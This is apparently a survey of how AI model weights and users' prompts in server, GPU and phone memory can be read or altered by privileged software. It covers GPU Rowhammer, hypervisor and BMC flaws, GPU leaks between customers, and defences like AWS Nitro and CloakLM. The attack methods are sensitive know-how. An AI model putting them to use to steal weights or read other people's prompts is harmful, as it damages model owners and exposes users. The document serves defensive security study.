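The undetected error did not stop any programs, so the researchers had time to use the method from *GPUBreach*, which gave them root access with both ECC and the IOMMU on. This is the most worrying result in these papers, but it depends on a single error in four of the card's 384 banks. The attack took about four days to prepare and under two minutes to carry out. An operator watching the card's error counters during the preparation could notice an unusual number of corrected errors.

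The GPUThor paper demonstrates the attack gaining root with ECC on for only one card, the A6000. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reported that it does so on all four cards. The A5000 is probably easier to attack, since it had far more double and triple bit flips, but the researchers did not get to test it with ECC.

| Work | Cards with flips | Cards without flips | Access to the host |
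|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 16 of 17 RTX A6000 | All 8 RTX 6000 Ada | All memory, with IOMMU and ECC off |
| Wan and colleagues | RTX 3060, RTX A6000 | | All memory and root, with IOMMU off |
| *GPUBreach* | RTX A6000 | Laptop RTX 3080, L4 | Root, with IOMMU on and ECC off |
| *GPUThor* | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | Laptop RTX 3080, A10, A30, L4, L40, RTX 4090, several Ada workstation cards | Root on the A6000, with IOMMU and ECC on |

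Turning on both protections still makes an attack much harder, because the attacker then needs one of the rare triple flips. OSG (2026), which pools computing capacity for researchers, told its operators after *GPUThor* that a driver update alone would not solve the problem. It advised them to check that ECC and the IOMMU were on, starting with GDDR6 cards that several people share.

### Cards with HBM

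Companies run the largest models on data-centre cards with HBM, and nobody has publicly shown a Rowhammer attack on one. *GPUThor* found no bit flips on an A30, which has HBM2, and *GPUHammer* had found none on an A100. On their project's website, Lin and colleagues list the H100 as not currently affected.

This evidence is limited because the *GPUThor* test covered only one gigabyte of memory on the A30 and used a method designed for the defences in GDDR6. Hu and colleagues cite earlier research that found Rowhammer flips in HBM2 chips. According to *GPUBreach*, NVIDIA's security notice says that cards from the Hopper and Blackwell generations, which include its main HBM cards for AI, may be affected. HBM3 has error correction inside the memory chip, which can hide single flips but may not stop several at once.

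For now, GPU Rowhammer mainly threatens smaller models on workstation or desktop cards, especially where strangers share the card. The A6000 has 48 GB of memory, enough for a quantised version of the 70-billion-weight example model.

### Escaping from a virtual machine

An attacker can start by renting a virtual machine, which gives them full control of that machine. To reach other virtual machines on the same server, the attacker needs to exploit a flaw in the hypervisor or gain control of the tools that administrators use to manage it.

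In March 2025 Broadcom fixed three flaws in its VMware ESXi hypervisor that attackers were already using: CVE-2025-22224, CVE-2025-22225 and CVE-2025-22226. An attacker with administrator rights in one guest could use the first to take over the host process that runs that guest, and the second to break out of that process into the hypervisor's kernel. The third leaks memory from the host process. Together they can give the attacker access to the memory of every guest on the server.

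In December 2025, intruders broke into a victim's network through a VPN device and used tools that appeared to exploit these flaws. The security company Huntress investigated and found traces in the tools suggesting that someone had been working on them since February 2024, more than a year before the fix. The largest clouds do not generally run their AI servers on ESXi, but many companies use it in their own data centres, where they might host a licensed model.

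An intruder who controls the management software can gain privileged access without a hypervisor flaw. Hackers working for the Chinese state, according to US and Canadian government agencies, used a backdoor called BRICKSTORM to stay inside companies' networks, often on VMware management servers. Google's Mandiant reported in September 2025 that the hackers went unnoticed for an average of 393 days.

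From the management server, the hackers could copy any virtual machine without logging in to it. The agencies reported in December 2025 that the hackers had stolen snapshots of cloned machines to extract passwords and other credentials. Mandiant's examples of cloned machines include domain controllers, which store the passwords for a whole company. The hackers could find these credentials on the virtual disks, but snapshots that included memory could also have given them decrypted weights.

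Some attacks leak the host's memory to a guest without taking control of the host. Processors predict which instructions will come next and start running them early, which can leave traces of secret data. VMScape, which researchers at ETH Zurich published in September 2025, uses such traces to let a guest read the memory of the host process that runs it. It affects all generations of AMD's Zen processors up to Zen 5 and some older Intel ones. The researchers used it to extract a disk encryption key.

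VMScape reads about 32 bytes per second on an AMD Zen 4 processor. At that rate, copying the 140 GB example model would take almost 140 years, and copying an 8,192-token prompt would take about 17 minutes if it stayed in place that long. Reading an encryption key takes seconds once the attacker has found it. Leaks like this are too slow to copy weights directly, but an attacker who has obtained an encrypted weights file elsewhere could use a stolen key to decrypt it. Linux developers have released a fix.

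VMScape reads memory from the host process that belongs to the attacker's own guest. But in 2025, researchers at VU Amsterdam combined two older processor flaws to take a web server's private key from another guest on Google Cloud.

### Taking over the management hardware

To attack a server's BMC, an intruder first has to reach the BMC's network. Operators are supposed to keep that network separate, but some BMCs are directly on the internet. The intruder then needs valid credentials or a way to bypass the login.

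CVE-2024-54085, a flaw that Eclypsium disclosed in March 2025, let anyone who could reach a server's management interface take control without a password. The flaw is in baseboard management controller (BMC) software from AMI that several server makers use. In June 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of flaws that attackers are known to use, the first BMC flaw on that list.

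Two flaws in Supermicro's BMCs, CVE-2025-12006 and CVE-2025-12007, let an attacker who is already a BMC administrator install altered firmware. A BMC is supposed to accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, but the flaws are in the code that checks this, so the BMC treats the altered firmware as genuine. The altered firmware stays in place when the operator reinstalls the operating system or replaces the disks. A customer who returns a rented server could in principle leave such firmware behind for the next customer.

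To reach a model through the BMC, the attacker usually has to restart the server, for instance from a different disk image. The restart interrupts the service, but it may not look suspicious because operators restart servers for many ordinary reasons. An attack through a compromised DPU can be quicker because it may not need a restart.

### What has happened in real incidents

There is no publicly known case of someone stealing a model's weights from the memory of a running server, and no public report appears to describe criminals or spies using GPU Rowhammer.

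In the known leaks of model weights, people took files. In October 2022 intruders broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, which sells AI story and image generation, and its image model soon circulated online. Meta's first LLaMA model spread through file-sharing networks in March 2023, about a week after Meta began giving the weights to approved researchers. The "miqu" leak came from a customer that had the file.

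Insiders have stolen other AI secrets. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential documents about Google's AI supercomputers to a personal account.

Attackers have also taken control of many AI servers with no sign that they wanted the models. In 2024 the security company Oligo described a campaign against Ray, a program that spreads AI work over many machines. Operators had left Ray's control interface open to the internet with no password, so anyone could run code on the servers. The attackers mostly used the GPUs to mine cryptocurrency, but they could also have read models, prompts and stored passwords. In 2021 the Iranian company Amnpardaz found malicious firmware in the management controllers (BMCs) of HPE servers, where attackers had used it to wipe the disks repeatedly.

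The lack of a known theft from memory is only weak evidence that none has occurred. Copying memory leaves few traces, and a restart may erase them. A company that discovers that its weights were stolen may have no legal duty to announce it, since most breach-notification laws concern personal data.

Thieves have also had easier options, because many companies keep unencrypted weights files in storage that dozens of employees and programs can reach. Encrypting those files and restricting the keys would make memory a more attractive target. The BRICKSTORM hackers already had the access needed to steal weights from memory, since they could copy whole virtual machines. They went undetected for more than a year on average.

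## Which deployments leave model memory exposed?

An AI company can run its model on its own servers, rent machines from a cloud company, or hand the model over to a customer. Without a TEE, privileged software can read the model in all three cases. The cases differ in who controls that software and whose secrets it can read.

### A lab's own servers

When an AI lab owns its servers, its staff control the kernel, any hypervisor, the firmware and the management controllers. They can read and alter everything in memory, and no outside company has the same access. The weights are at risk from an employee who misuses this access or an intruder who gains it. The lab bears the loss if someone copies the weights, but users' prompts are also exposed, and users cannot check how the lab restricts its staff.

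Few labs can serve all their users from their own machines. Jain and colleagues note that labs also run inference on rented accelerators to keep up with demand. A lab that trains a model entirely on its own machines may therefore still expose the finished weights to privileged software run by other companies.

### Rented machines

A bare-metal customer rents a whole physical server with no hypervisor under its operating system. The customer's kernel controls memory and programs the IOMMU, so it can limit what the provider's cards reach by DMA. The provider still controls the firmware and the BMC, and often a DPU. It has no snapshot feature to copy the customer's memory, but it can restart the server with different software, or read memory through the DPU if the protections are off. The customer and its users bear the risk, and they also depend on the provider to remove any malicious firmware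 left by an earlier customer.

In an ordinary cloud virtual machine, the cloud company's hypervisor can read and alter all of the guest's main memory. Even if staff cannot log in to the host, which AWS says is true of its servers, the customer still has to trust the software running on it.

The host can still access a GPU after assigning the whole card to a customer's rented virtual machine. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) confirms that a driver on the host can reach the assigned card's control registers and memory. NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks most of this access, which remains open on an ordinary card.

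The host can also reassign the card from one guest to another, along with any data left in the card's memory. The customer and its users bear these risks.

### GPUs shared by several customers

A small model may use only part of a large GPU, so operators often divide a GPU among customers. If the customers' programs run in containers, anyone with root access to the host can read and alter all the programs, and so can a customer who escapes from a container.

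Zhang and colleagues compare how well NVIDIA's methods of dividing a GPU separate customers. Multi-Process Service (MPS) runs everyone's GPU programs as if they were one program, with no separation between their memory addresses, so Zhang and colleagues warn against using it for customers who don't trust each other. Virtual GPU (vGPU) software gives each virtual machine its own addresses and part of the memory, and the customers take turns using the processing units. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) also divides the processing units and the paths to memory, so each customer has something close to a small separate GPU.

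All of these ways of dividing a card separate customers from one another, but the operator still controls the software that divides it and can read every part. Each customer therefore faces a risk from both the operator and the other customers on the card. Leaks between customers don't require privileged access, but the published leaks reveal much less than the operator can read.

In January 2024, Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* disclosed a data leak in GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. A GPU has small areas of fast "local memory" next to its processing units, where programs keep numbers they are working on. The affected GPUs did not clear this memory between programs, so the next program could read what the last one had left. An attacker only needed to be able to run an ordinary GPU program, and the code that read the memory could be under ten lines long.

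On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, each GPU call leaked about 5.5 MB. A language model with 7 billion weights and about 33 layers leaked about 181 MB per query. This included around 80 MB of weights, too little to copy the model but enough to recognise which public model it was. The attacker could then download that model. After that, the attacker needed only the input to the model's last layer, about 4 KB of numbers, and could multiply it by that layer's weights to get the next word of the answer.

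The researchers followed another user's chat this way, though some words were repeated, missing or slightly wrong. They had first replaced one part of llama.cpp, the victim's software, with a version that kept the whole 4 KB input in local memory. They say an attack on the original version is possible but more complicated.

When Trail of Bits published its findings, Apple had fixed its A17 and M3 chips, but an M2 MacBook Air was still vulnerable. Qualcomm had a firmware fix for some devices, and Imagination had released one in December 2023. AMD confirmed that its cards were still affected and was looking for a fix. NVIDIA and Arm said their GPUs were not affected, and the researchers found no leak on the Intel hardware they tested. The leak therefore mattered more for phones, laptops and AMD cards than for the NVIDIA cards in most AI data centres.

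LeftoverLocals let one user read data that another user had left in a small area of GPU memory. Fixing it does not stop the operator's driver from reading all of GPU memory, including all the weights, while the model is running.

### What leaks between MIG partitions

MIG offers the strongest separation of NVIDIA's methods, but Zhang and colleagues found a gap in it in 2023. A GPU keeps recently used page table entries in a cache called a TLB so that it doesn't have to look them up each time. MIG did not divide the last level of this cache between partitions, so a program in one partition could push out another's entries and slow its memory accesses. Two programs in different partitions could send each other bits by causing and detecting these slowdowns in an agreed pattern.

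The helper on the victim's side of this covert channel could be a malicious software library. On Puzl Cloud, a commercial service that rented out MIG partitions, the channel reached its top speed of 31 kilobits per second with about 99.8% accuracy. It still carried more than 25 kilobits per second while the GPU was training a neural network. At that speed, sending a prompt of 8,192 tokens takes about ten seconds, but the channel is far too slow to send a large model's weights.

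An attacker without a helper on the victim's side learns much less. In a preliminary test, the researchers always identified which of six machine-learning frameworks a neighbour was using, but they could not see the neighbour's data.

Gu, Levine and colleagues found in *Behind Bars* that the second version of MIG, introduced with the H100, also leaks timing information. Each time software starts a program on the GPU, the card issues instructions that keep memory operations in order, and these slightly delay certain memory reads in other partitions. A neighbour who times those reads can work out which language model is running. The pattern of delays also shows when the model is reading the prompt and when it is writing, so the neighbour can estimate the number of tokens in the prompt and the output. Those numbers may hint at the kind of task, but the neighbour cannot read the text. The researchers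 could not test MIG together with confidential mode because NVIDIA had not yet released a driver for the combination.

### Managed inference services

Many customers send prompts to a model service over the internet instead of renting a machine. The service controls the privileged software, or shares control with the cloud company whose machines it rents, and customers may not know which cloud company that is. Both companies may be able to read prompts and answers and to alter the model or its instructions. If customers upload their own fine-tuned weights, the service's software can copy those too.

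Users bear most of the risk and have the least information. An encrypted connection protects their prompts only until they reach the service, and even if a contract forbids staff to look at them, users can't verify that nobody did. Some services now run models in TEEs so that customers can check the machine through attestation. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) lists NEAR AI Cloud, RedPill, Venice, Tinfoil and Chutes among those that offer this in production. It describes Azure's version as a preview and Anthropic's as a design paper.

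### A proprietary model on a customer's premises

A bank or ministry that installs a company's model on its own servers keeps its data private. But this exposes the company to loss, because the customer's administrators can copy the weights or alter the model, for instance to remove its refusals.

This risk limits which models customers can get. According to NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, organisations that must keep data on-site often have to build their own models or use open ones, because owners of proprietary models want technical guarantees that the customer cannot extract the weights. NVIDIA sells hardware for such guarantees, so it has an interest in this argument, but the "miqu" leak shows that the problem is real.

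A sovereign cloud keeps data and operations under one country's laws, often with a local company running the machines. A customer might choose one to keep records away from a foreign cloud company. Without a TEE, the local company's hypervisor can read both the customer's records and the foreign developer's weights, and the local government may have legal power over that company. The developer may trust the local company less than the foreign cloud company, even though the customer trusts it more.

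### Phones, PCs and cars

A model on a phone or PC runs on hardware in the user's possession. PC owners usually have administrator rights from the start. Phone makers withhold these rights, but users can often obtain them by jailbreaking or rooting the phone. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng et al., 2026), a review of attacks on phone models, separates attackers who examine an app on their own phone from those who target someone else's. The first kind of attack is practical because the attacker controls the device and can take as long as necessary, while the second requires breaking into the victim's phone.

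*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) was the first large measurement. Among 46,753 Android apps, it found 1,468 that ran machine-learning models on the phone. In 602 of these (41%), the model was stored in an unencrypted file that anyone could copy from the app.

To extract encrypted models, the researchers ran apps on their own phones and searched memory for the decrypted versions. They picked 82 apps and got the machine-learning feature to start in 29. From these they extracted 18 models (62%, though the paper says 66%). The researchers found most of the models listed in the results when the app released its memory without first erasing them. Those 18 models were used in 347 apps.

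A failed automatic search is weak evidence that a model is protected. One text-recognition app decrypted and ran its model in an encrypted script inside a web page, and the researchers' usual automatic search missed it. They found the model by copying all of the app's working memory.

More recent results are mixed. *THEMIS* (2025) reports that the same memory method failed on nearly half of the encrypted models in a small trial. Some of the extracted files lacked information needed to use them, and some apps decrypted their models with functions the tool did not recognise. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), another review, describes a large study in which researchers took 48.81% of models straight from app packages. In that study, methods that read memory or measured side effects often failed on real apps, despite having worked in the laboratory.

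The same review gives a much higher figure for DeMistify, a tool that could reuse models from 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps (82.73%). DeMistify writes scripts that control the running app, so an attacker can have the app's own code handle the model. The attacker then has less need to understand how the developer encrypted or packed the file, and may be able to use the model even without extracting a clean copy of its weights.

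A model stolen from a phone can be valuable even if it is small. Google's SafetyCore service on Android checks images for nudity so that apps can blur them. Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025), in *Breaking SafetyCore*, found the service's model in an unencrypted file on a Pixel 6. They converted the model to a format that let them calculate gradients, then used the gradients to alter images so that the model misclassified them. They point out that encrypting the file would not have stopped someone with privileged access.

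Apple's own models are also readable. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante et al., 2026) examined 1,137 model files from iPhones, iPads, Macs and Apple TVs, and classed 368 as having unencrypted weights. Some of those classifications depend on a loose test. Of the 281 blocks of data the paper counted as unencrypted weights, 43 qualified only because the sampled numbers were all the same.

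The researchers also altered a model in place on a jailbroken virtual iPhone running iOS 26.1. The model helps decide whether to group events or show the most recent ones. Overwriting four weights (16 bytes) changed its answer for seven of eight test inputs and produced a tie for the eighth. They saw no check on the weights when the model ran. They tested the model directly and did not observe an iPhone feature acting on a false answer.

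Apple's protection comes from the read-only system disk, which the device verifies when it starts. On a normal iPhone, an attacker with root could read these models but could not change the files on that disk. Restarting the test device restored the original answers.

These examples are mostly small models for a single task. The largest that Sun and colleagues extracted was about 20 MB. Language models on phones are larger, and *TZ-LLM* (2025) warns that jailbreaking a phone can expose them in the same way. It proposes running them inside TrustZone, the TEE on Arm processors. Copying the weights is no threat to an openly published model such as Google's Gemma 4, but malware with root access could still read the user's prompts or change the model's answers.

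Cars fall between phones and servers. The manufacturer controls the software and usually locks it, but the owner has the hardware for years and can take it apart. There seem to be no public measurements for cars like those for phone apps.

### The configurations compared

The table assumes that there is no TEE. "Text" means prompts and answers.

| Deployment | Who controls the privileged software | What they can read | What they can alter | Who bears the risk |
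|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab's own servers | The lab | Weights and text | Weights and text | The lab for weights, users for text |
| Rented bare metal | The customer runs the kernel; the provider keeps the firmware, BMC and often a DPU | Customer: everything. Provider: main memory, if DMA protections are off | Customer: everything. Provider: firmware and startup software, and memory if DMA protections are off | The customer and its users |
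| Cloud virtual machine with a whole GPU | The cloud company, below the guest | All of the guest's main memory, and GPU memory by less tested routes | The same | The customer and its users |
| GPU shared by containers, vGPU or MIG | Whoever runs the host | Every customer's weights and text | The same | Every customer on the card |
| Managed inference service | The service and any cloud company it rents from | Text, the service's weights and any that customers upload | The same, including standing instructions | Users for text, model owners for weights |
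| Customer's premises | The customer | The model owner's weights and the customer's own text | The same | Mainly the model owner |
| Sovereign cloud | The local operator | Weights and text | The same | The model owner and the customer |
| Phone, PC or car | The device's owner, after a jailbreak if it is locked, or malware with root | Weights and the user's text | The same, though some changes disappear at restart | The model owner, or the user if malware is in control |

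### Partial protection that can mislead

A deployment can include a TEE and still leave the model exposed. One common case is a confidential VM paired with an ordinary GPU. Devices cannot read the guest's encrypted memory, so the guest copies data into a staging buffer outside its protected memory, where both the device and the host can read it, as Gu, Stephen and colleagues describe. This is safe for a disk or network card, because the guest encrypts the data first and the device only has to store it or pass it on. An ordinary GPU has to compute on the data and shares no key with the guest, so the guest must send it unencrypted.

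The host can then copy the weights from the buffer or from the GPU's memory, and may be able to recover prompts from the activations. The processor's attestation can still be correct, because it confirms that the virtual machine is protected but doesn't cover the GPU.

A GPU that supports confidential mode also leaves model memory exposed when the mode is off. A host administrator can change the setting with NVIDIA's tools or through the BMC, and the change takes effect at the card's next reset. NVIDIA also provides a developer setting that runs software much as confidential mode does but lifts some protections to allow debugging tools. A program may work normally with confidential mode off or in the developer setting, so the guest has to check the card's signed report, including the mode, before it sends any weights, and check again after a reset.

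In a cluster, a request may pass through many machines, and Jain and colleagues note that one server without confidential mode is enough to break the protection of the whole cluster. What that server exposes to its operator depends on how the work is divided. If eight servers each hold an eighth of the model, the unprotected one exposes an eighth of the weights, along with activations from every user's requests. If each server holds a complete copy, the unprotected one exposes all the weights and the text of the requests it handles. An unprotected gateway that decrypts requests before passing them to protected servers exposes the text of those requests but holds no weights.

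The software that manages a cluster can also get around the protection of a confidential VM. Many operators use Kubernetes, which starts containers on a group of machines and lets its administrators run commands inside them. *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov et al., 2026) warns that Kubernetes administrators can access the contents of confidential VMs. The VM blocks the hypervisor from reading its memory, but a person with the right account can get the data through the software running inside it.

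Data can also be exposed on the links between GPUs. On NVIDIA's Hopper cards, such as the H100, the protected mode for multiple GPUs encrypts PCIe traffic but not NVLink traffic. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the newer HGX B200 and B300 systems encrypt NVLink for up to eight GPUs. For larger models, protection may end at the edge of the server or the rack. Jain and colleagues name the rack-sized Vera Rubin NVL72 as the largest protected group, and say that confidential mode does not encrypt the InfiniBand or Ethernet traffic between racks. The serving software has to encrypt that traffic.

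It is less clear who could exploit an unencrypted NVLink. Jain and colleagues suggest that one customer's GPU might read the memory of another customer's GPU on the same links, but the work they cite concerns RDMA, which lets servers access each other's memory over a network, and does not demonstrate an attack over NVLink. The network between servers is the more immediate concern, since the operator runs the switches and can copy the traffic.

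### How much inference runs without a TEE

Jain and colleagues write that most inference today runs without confidential computing, but give no usage figures. They cite studies that found a slowdown of about 10% to 20%, and infer that companies avoid TEEs for this reason.

That conclusion is weaker for newer hardware. NVIDIA reports that inference on its Blackwell cards runs at up to 98% of normal speed with confidential mode on, though this is the manufacturer's best result. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a fairly steady loss of throughput on the older H100, and the larger of two models reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests than without protection. Companies may also avoid TEEs for reasons other than speed, such as having older cards or needing to set up attestation.

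The best available usage figure comes from a Linux Foundation survey sponsored by Broadcom, which sells virtualisation software. *Virtual Machines, Agentic AI and the Mix of Workloads* (Lawson, 2026) reports that 12% of surveyed organisations use confidential computing for AI workloads and 26% plan to in the coming year. An organisation that protects one small project presumably counts the same as one that protects everything, so the share of these organisations' AI work that runs in TEEs could be well below 12%.

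The survey counts organisations, but a few very large services handle much of the world's inference. If one of them moved its main model into TEEs, the share of protected requests could jump while the survey results barely changed. Gartner predicts that confidential computing will secure more than 75% of processing in shared infrastructure by 2029, according to TechTarget's *AI, analytics push data-in-use protection up priority list*. This prediction covers all kinds of computing, so it doesn't show how much AI inference is protected now.

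Jain and colleagues are probably right that most inference is unprotected, since the survey figure is low and few services offer TEEs in production. But nobody appears to have published a count of requests, tokens or GPUs, so any exact percentage would be a guess.

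## How much protection is possible without a trusted execution environment?

Without a TEE, at least one layer of privileged software can read the memory it manages. An operator can still keep that layer small, leave out the functions that staff would need to copy memory, and make it hard for anyone to install different software. Software can also scatter the weights in memory so that a raw copy is harder to use. These measures can stop many intruders and dishonest employees, but they give outsiders little proof that the operator itself isn't reading or altering the model.

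### The AWS Nitro System

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, makes the strongest claims for protection of this kind. It rents out virtual machines on servers built around its Nitro System, launched in 2017. On an ordinary host, the hypervisor runs beside storage and network software and administrators' login tools. AWS moved most of this work to dedicated computers in the same server, called Nitro Cards. According to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, every component that communicates with the outside runs on these cards, which are physically separate from the main board that runs customers' programs. A security chip protects the main board's firmware against unauthorised changes.

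The main processor runs only a small hypervisor, which allocates memory and processor time. Wilson (2026), in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, says the hypervisor has no shell, remote login or debugging interface. Staff maintain the servers through a fixed set of commands, and the system logs each use. AWS says that nobody can log in to a host or read an instance's memory, and that none of the maintenance commands gives access to customers' data. The drawback is that engineers can't inspect a production server when a subtle fault appears, so they sometimes have to work with the customer to reproduce it on separate test hardware.

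AWS makes the same claim for data that customers send to a GPU. In 2024 it said the claim covered its P4, P5, G5 and G6 GPU instances and its Trainium and Inferentia chips (AWSInsider, 2024). The hypervisor assigns the GPU directly to the instance, whose own driver then runs the card. An ordinary host could still open the card's memory window for itself. If Nitro works as AWS describes, its software has no function for doing this, and AWS staff can't add one.

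AWS also restricts the features that, on other clouds, copy a guest's memory. AWS's *Confidential computing* says that the software handling snapshots and hibernation encrypts the memory end to end, so that staff can't read it. The BRICKSTORM hackers copied whole virtual machines from their victims' management servers, but a thief with an AWS employee's account should find no command for doing so. Nitro doesn't by itself protect an instance from the people who run it, or from a thief with the customer's own administrator account.

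### NCC Group's review

In late 2022 AWS hired the security consultancy NCC Group to review the design. *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System* (Redford and Kuan, 2023), the French edition of the resulting report, covers seven claims, including that no employee can log in to a host, that no maintenance command can reach customers' data, and that hosts run only tested and signed software from an authorised deployment service. The reviewers found no gap in the design that would undermine any of the seven.

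To use a maintenance command, an employee needs a token that expires quickly and works only for certain resources. Quotas limit how many machines one person can affect. Staff can't run commands of their own, switch off the controls in an emergency or give one server a special version of the software. This last rule makes it harder to steal a particular company's weights, because an employee couldn't quietly install an altered hypervisor on that company's server.

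NCC Group's review did not assess the hypervisor, the cards, their firmware or the physical security of the data centres, which are the parts that matter most for reading a model in memory. NCC Group relied on interviews with AWS engineers and on AWS's documents, did no hands-on testing, and said it could not confirm that AWS had built the system as designed. It also gave no assurance about later changes that AWS might choose or be forced to make, which would include changes under a government order.

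The review is therefore good evidence that the design was sound as of early 2023, but it provides little evidence about whether a programming error in the hypervisor could let one customer read another's weights.

### The Nitro Isolation Engine

AWS has since addressed part of that gap with the Nitro Isolation Engine, a small program it released in June 2026 for servers with its newest chip, Graviton5. *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) describes how the engine sits beneath the hypervisor and controls the second layer of address translation, which determines the physical memory each guest can use. The main hypervisor still decides when to create, schedule or move virtual machines, but according to Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation*, it can no longer access their memory directly. It has to send requests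 to the engine, which checks each one and erases memory before another guest can use it.

This implies that the hypervisor still has that privilege on Nitro servers without the engine. Customers using those servers depend on AWS having written a hypervisor that doesn't misuse the privilege and has no flaw that lets an attacker misuse it.

The Nitro Isolation Engine is small enough for AWS to prove mathematically that much of its code is correct. Unlike testing, which covers only the cases engineers try, a proof covers every possible case if its assumptions hold. AWS's proof and the definitions behind it run to 330,000 lines, and a program called Isabelle/HOL checks them step by step. Northwest Quantum Nexus' *Isabelle/HOL* reports that an off-the-shelf laptop could check a 250,000-line version in half an hour. Outsiders could therefore repeat the check on an ordinary laptop if they had the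 files. Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, says that AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs.

The proof shows that no unauthorised party can read a guest's private data (confidentiality) or change it (integrity). It also shows that each verified call meets its specification, without runtime errors or access to the wrong memory.

Confidentiality here means that if two servers look identical to an observer but hold different secrets in a guest's memory, they must still look identical after the engine performs the same step on both. Any visible difference would tell the observer something about the secret. The only exception is information that a guest is allowed to release.

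The proof doesn't yet cover the whole engine. Mulligan wrote in December 2025 that the engine provably behaves as specified "for all operations", but the 2026 conference abstract by Chong, Dockins and colleagues gives a narrower list: the core calls for managing virtual machines, guest power management, various utility calls and part of the memory fault handling. They have yet to verify PCI device management and interrupt handling. GPUs are PCI devices, so the proof doesn't yet cover the code that would assign a GPU to a guest.

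The proof also assumes that the hardware and the compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, work correctly. It probably wouldn't cover a leak like VMScape, which comes from the processor's own behaviour. AWS deals with that risk separately. According to its document *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*, customers' instances never share the fastest processor caches or run on the same core at once.

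AWS does not appear to have said that any GPU instance has the Isolation Engine. The engine launched on the general-purpose M9g and M9gd instances and comes with every Graviton5 instance. In slides, Wilson describes a paper on the engine as covering isolation "across all AWS workloads", but AWS named only Graviton5 in the launch announcement.

In December 2026 AWS announced more Graviton5 instances, including a type with up to 3 TB of memory, according to TechRadar's *‘We're building the foundation for the agentic era’* (2026). A model with 1 TB of weights would fit in that memory but run far more slowly than on GPUs. PCQuest's *AWS re:Invent 2026* (2026) reports that for large models AWS announced P7 servers, which join 72 NVIDIA GPUs. These servers use NVIDIA's Vera Rubin system, which normally comes with NVIDIA's own processors, not Graviton5.

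### What a customer can check

Since 2025 customers have been able to verify which software an instance started with. AWS can give an instance a NitroTPM, a virtual version of the security chip (TPM) found in many computers. During startup, each stage calculates a hash of the next component before running it. NitroTPM combines that hash with the value it already holds:

new value = hash(old value, hash of next component)

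Software can add to this value but can't set it directly, so the final value depends on every component and their order. The customer gets a signed copy and compares it with the value expected for an approved machine image. AWS describes the result as cryptographic proof that only trusted software, drivers and boot processes are running on the instance.

A model's owner can use this to protect the weights from the people who run the instance. The owner encrypts the weights and has a key service release the decryption key only to an instance with the right value. If the approved image has no login or debugging tools, even the customer's administrators have no ordinary way to read the weights after the program decrypts them.

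The measurements describe the software inside the instance, and the Nitro System beneath it signs them. A malicious hypervisor could therefore report the expected measurements while different software is running. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024) similarly says that users of AWS's enclaves, small isolated machines that customers use to keep data from their own staff, have to assume that the hypervisor is not malicious. AWS can also update the hypervisor and the cards' firmware while instances keep running. This allows quick security fixes, but the software beneath an instance can change without a noticeable interruption.

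| What the customer wants to know | Evidence | What the customer still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Did the instance start the expected software? | Signed measurements from NitroTPM | The Nitro System that signs them |
| Does the Isolation Engine keep guests' data private? | A proof for part of the engine, on Graviton5 only | That AWS's servers run the code it proved |
| Do the hypervisor and cards give staff no access? | NCC Group's review of the design | That AWS built what it designed |
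| Will AWS keep it that way? | A commitment in AWS's service terms | AWS, and the governments with power over it |

Companies disagree about whether this counts as confidential computing. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group whose members include Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, defines the term as protecting data in use by computing in a hardware-based, attested TEE. AWS defines it more broadly, as using specialised hardware and firmware to protect code and data from outside access during processing. Every Nitro instance meets the AWS definition, even if the customer never checks an attestation.

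AWS reasonably defends its definition by arguing that customers care most about protection from the cloud operator, which Nitro provides by default, with no changes to their software. This helps customers who would never set up a TEE.

Wilson's slides say that confidential computing "fundamentally requires trust", which is also true of TEEs, whose users have to trust the chip's manufacturer. But with a TEE from Intel or AMD, one company runs the server and another vouches for it, whereas AWS does both with Nitro. The consortium's definition is therefore more useful to a model owner who wants protection from the cloud company itself. Nitro protects well against a dishonest employee or a stolen staff password, but the owner has to rely mainly on a contract for protection against a decision by AWS or a government order.

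### Scattering the weights in GPU memory

Few operators can design their own servers, but any of them can change the software that serves a model. CloakLM, which Jain and colleagues presented in June 2026, tries to make a stolen copy of GPU memory useless by breaking up the order of its contents. It adds about 300 lines of code to PyTorch and vLLM, a common program for serving language models.

CloakLM loads the layers in random order, so that someone watching the PCIe link can't tell which is which. It scatters the weights across GPU memory in 2 MB pages and sets the page tables so that the model can still access them. It also fills the link with meaningless traffic, which leaves less capacity for a thief.

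CloakLM's scattering cut the share of Llama-3.1-8B's address ranges stored in neighbouring physical pages from 91% to 2%. The researchers had rebuilt up to 11 GB of an unprotected model in about eight hours, but with CloakLM they could not rebuild even 64 MB in that time. That amount fills only 32 pages, but they can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ orders.

Shuffling took about 1.5 seconds per GPU and did not measurably slow the model's answers. The extra PCIe traffic added 9 seconds to the loading time of the model with 8 billion weights and 36 seconds to that of one with 30 billion.

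The traffic raised the time to copy 48 GB from about 45 seconds to over 8 minutes. At the same rates, a model with 1 TB of weights would take about 16 minutes without CloakLM and 2.8 hours with it. But an operator would spread such a model over many GPUs, and each may have its own link:

| | 48 GB (measured) | 1 TB over one link | 1 TB over eight links at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without CloakLM | 45 seconds | 16 minutes | 2 minutes |
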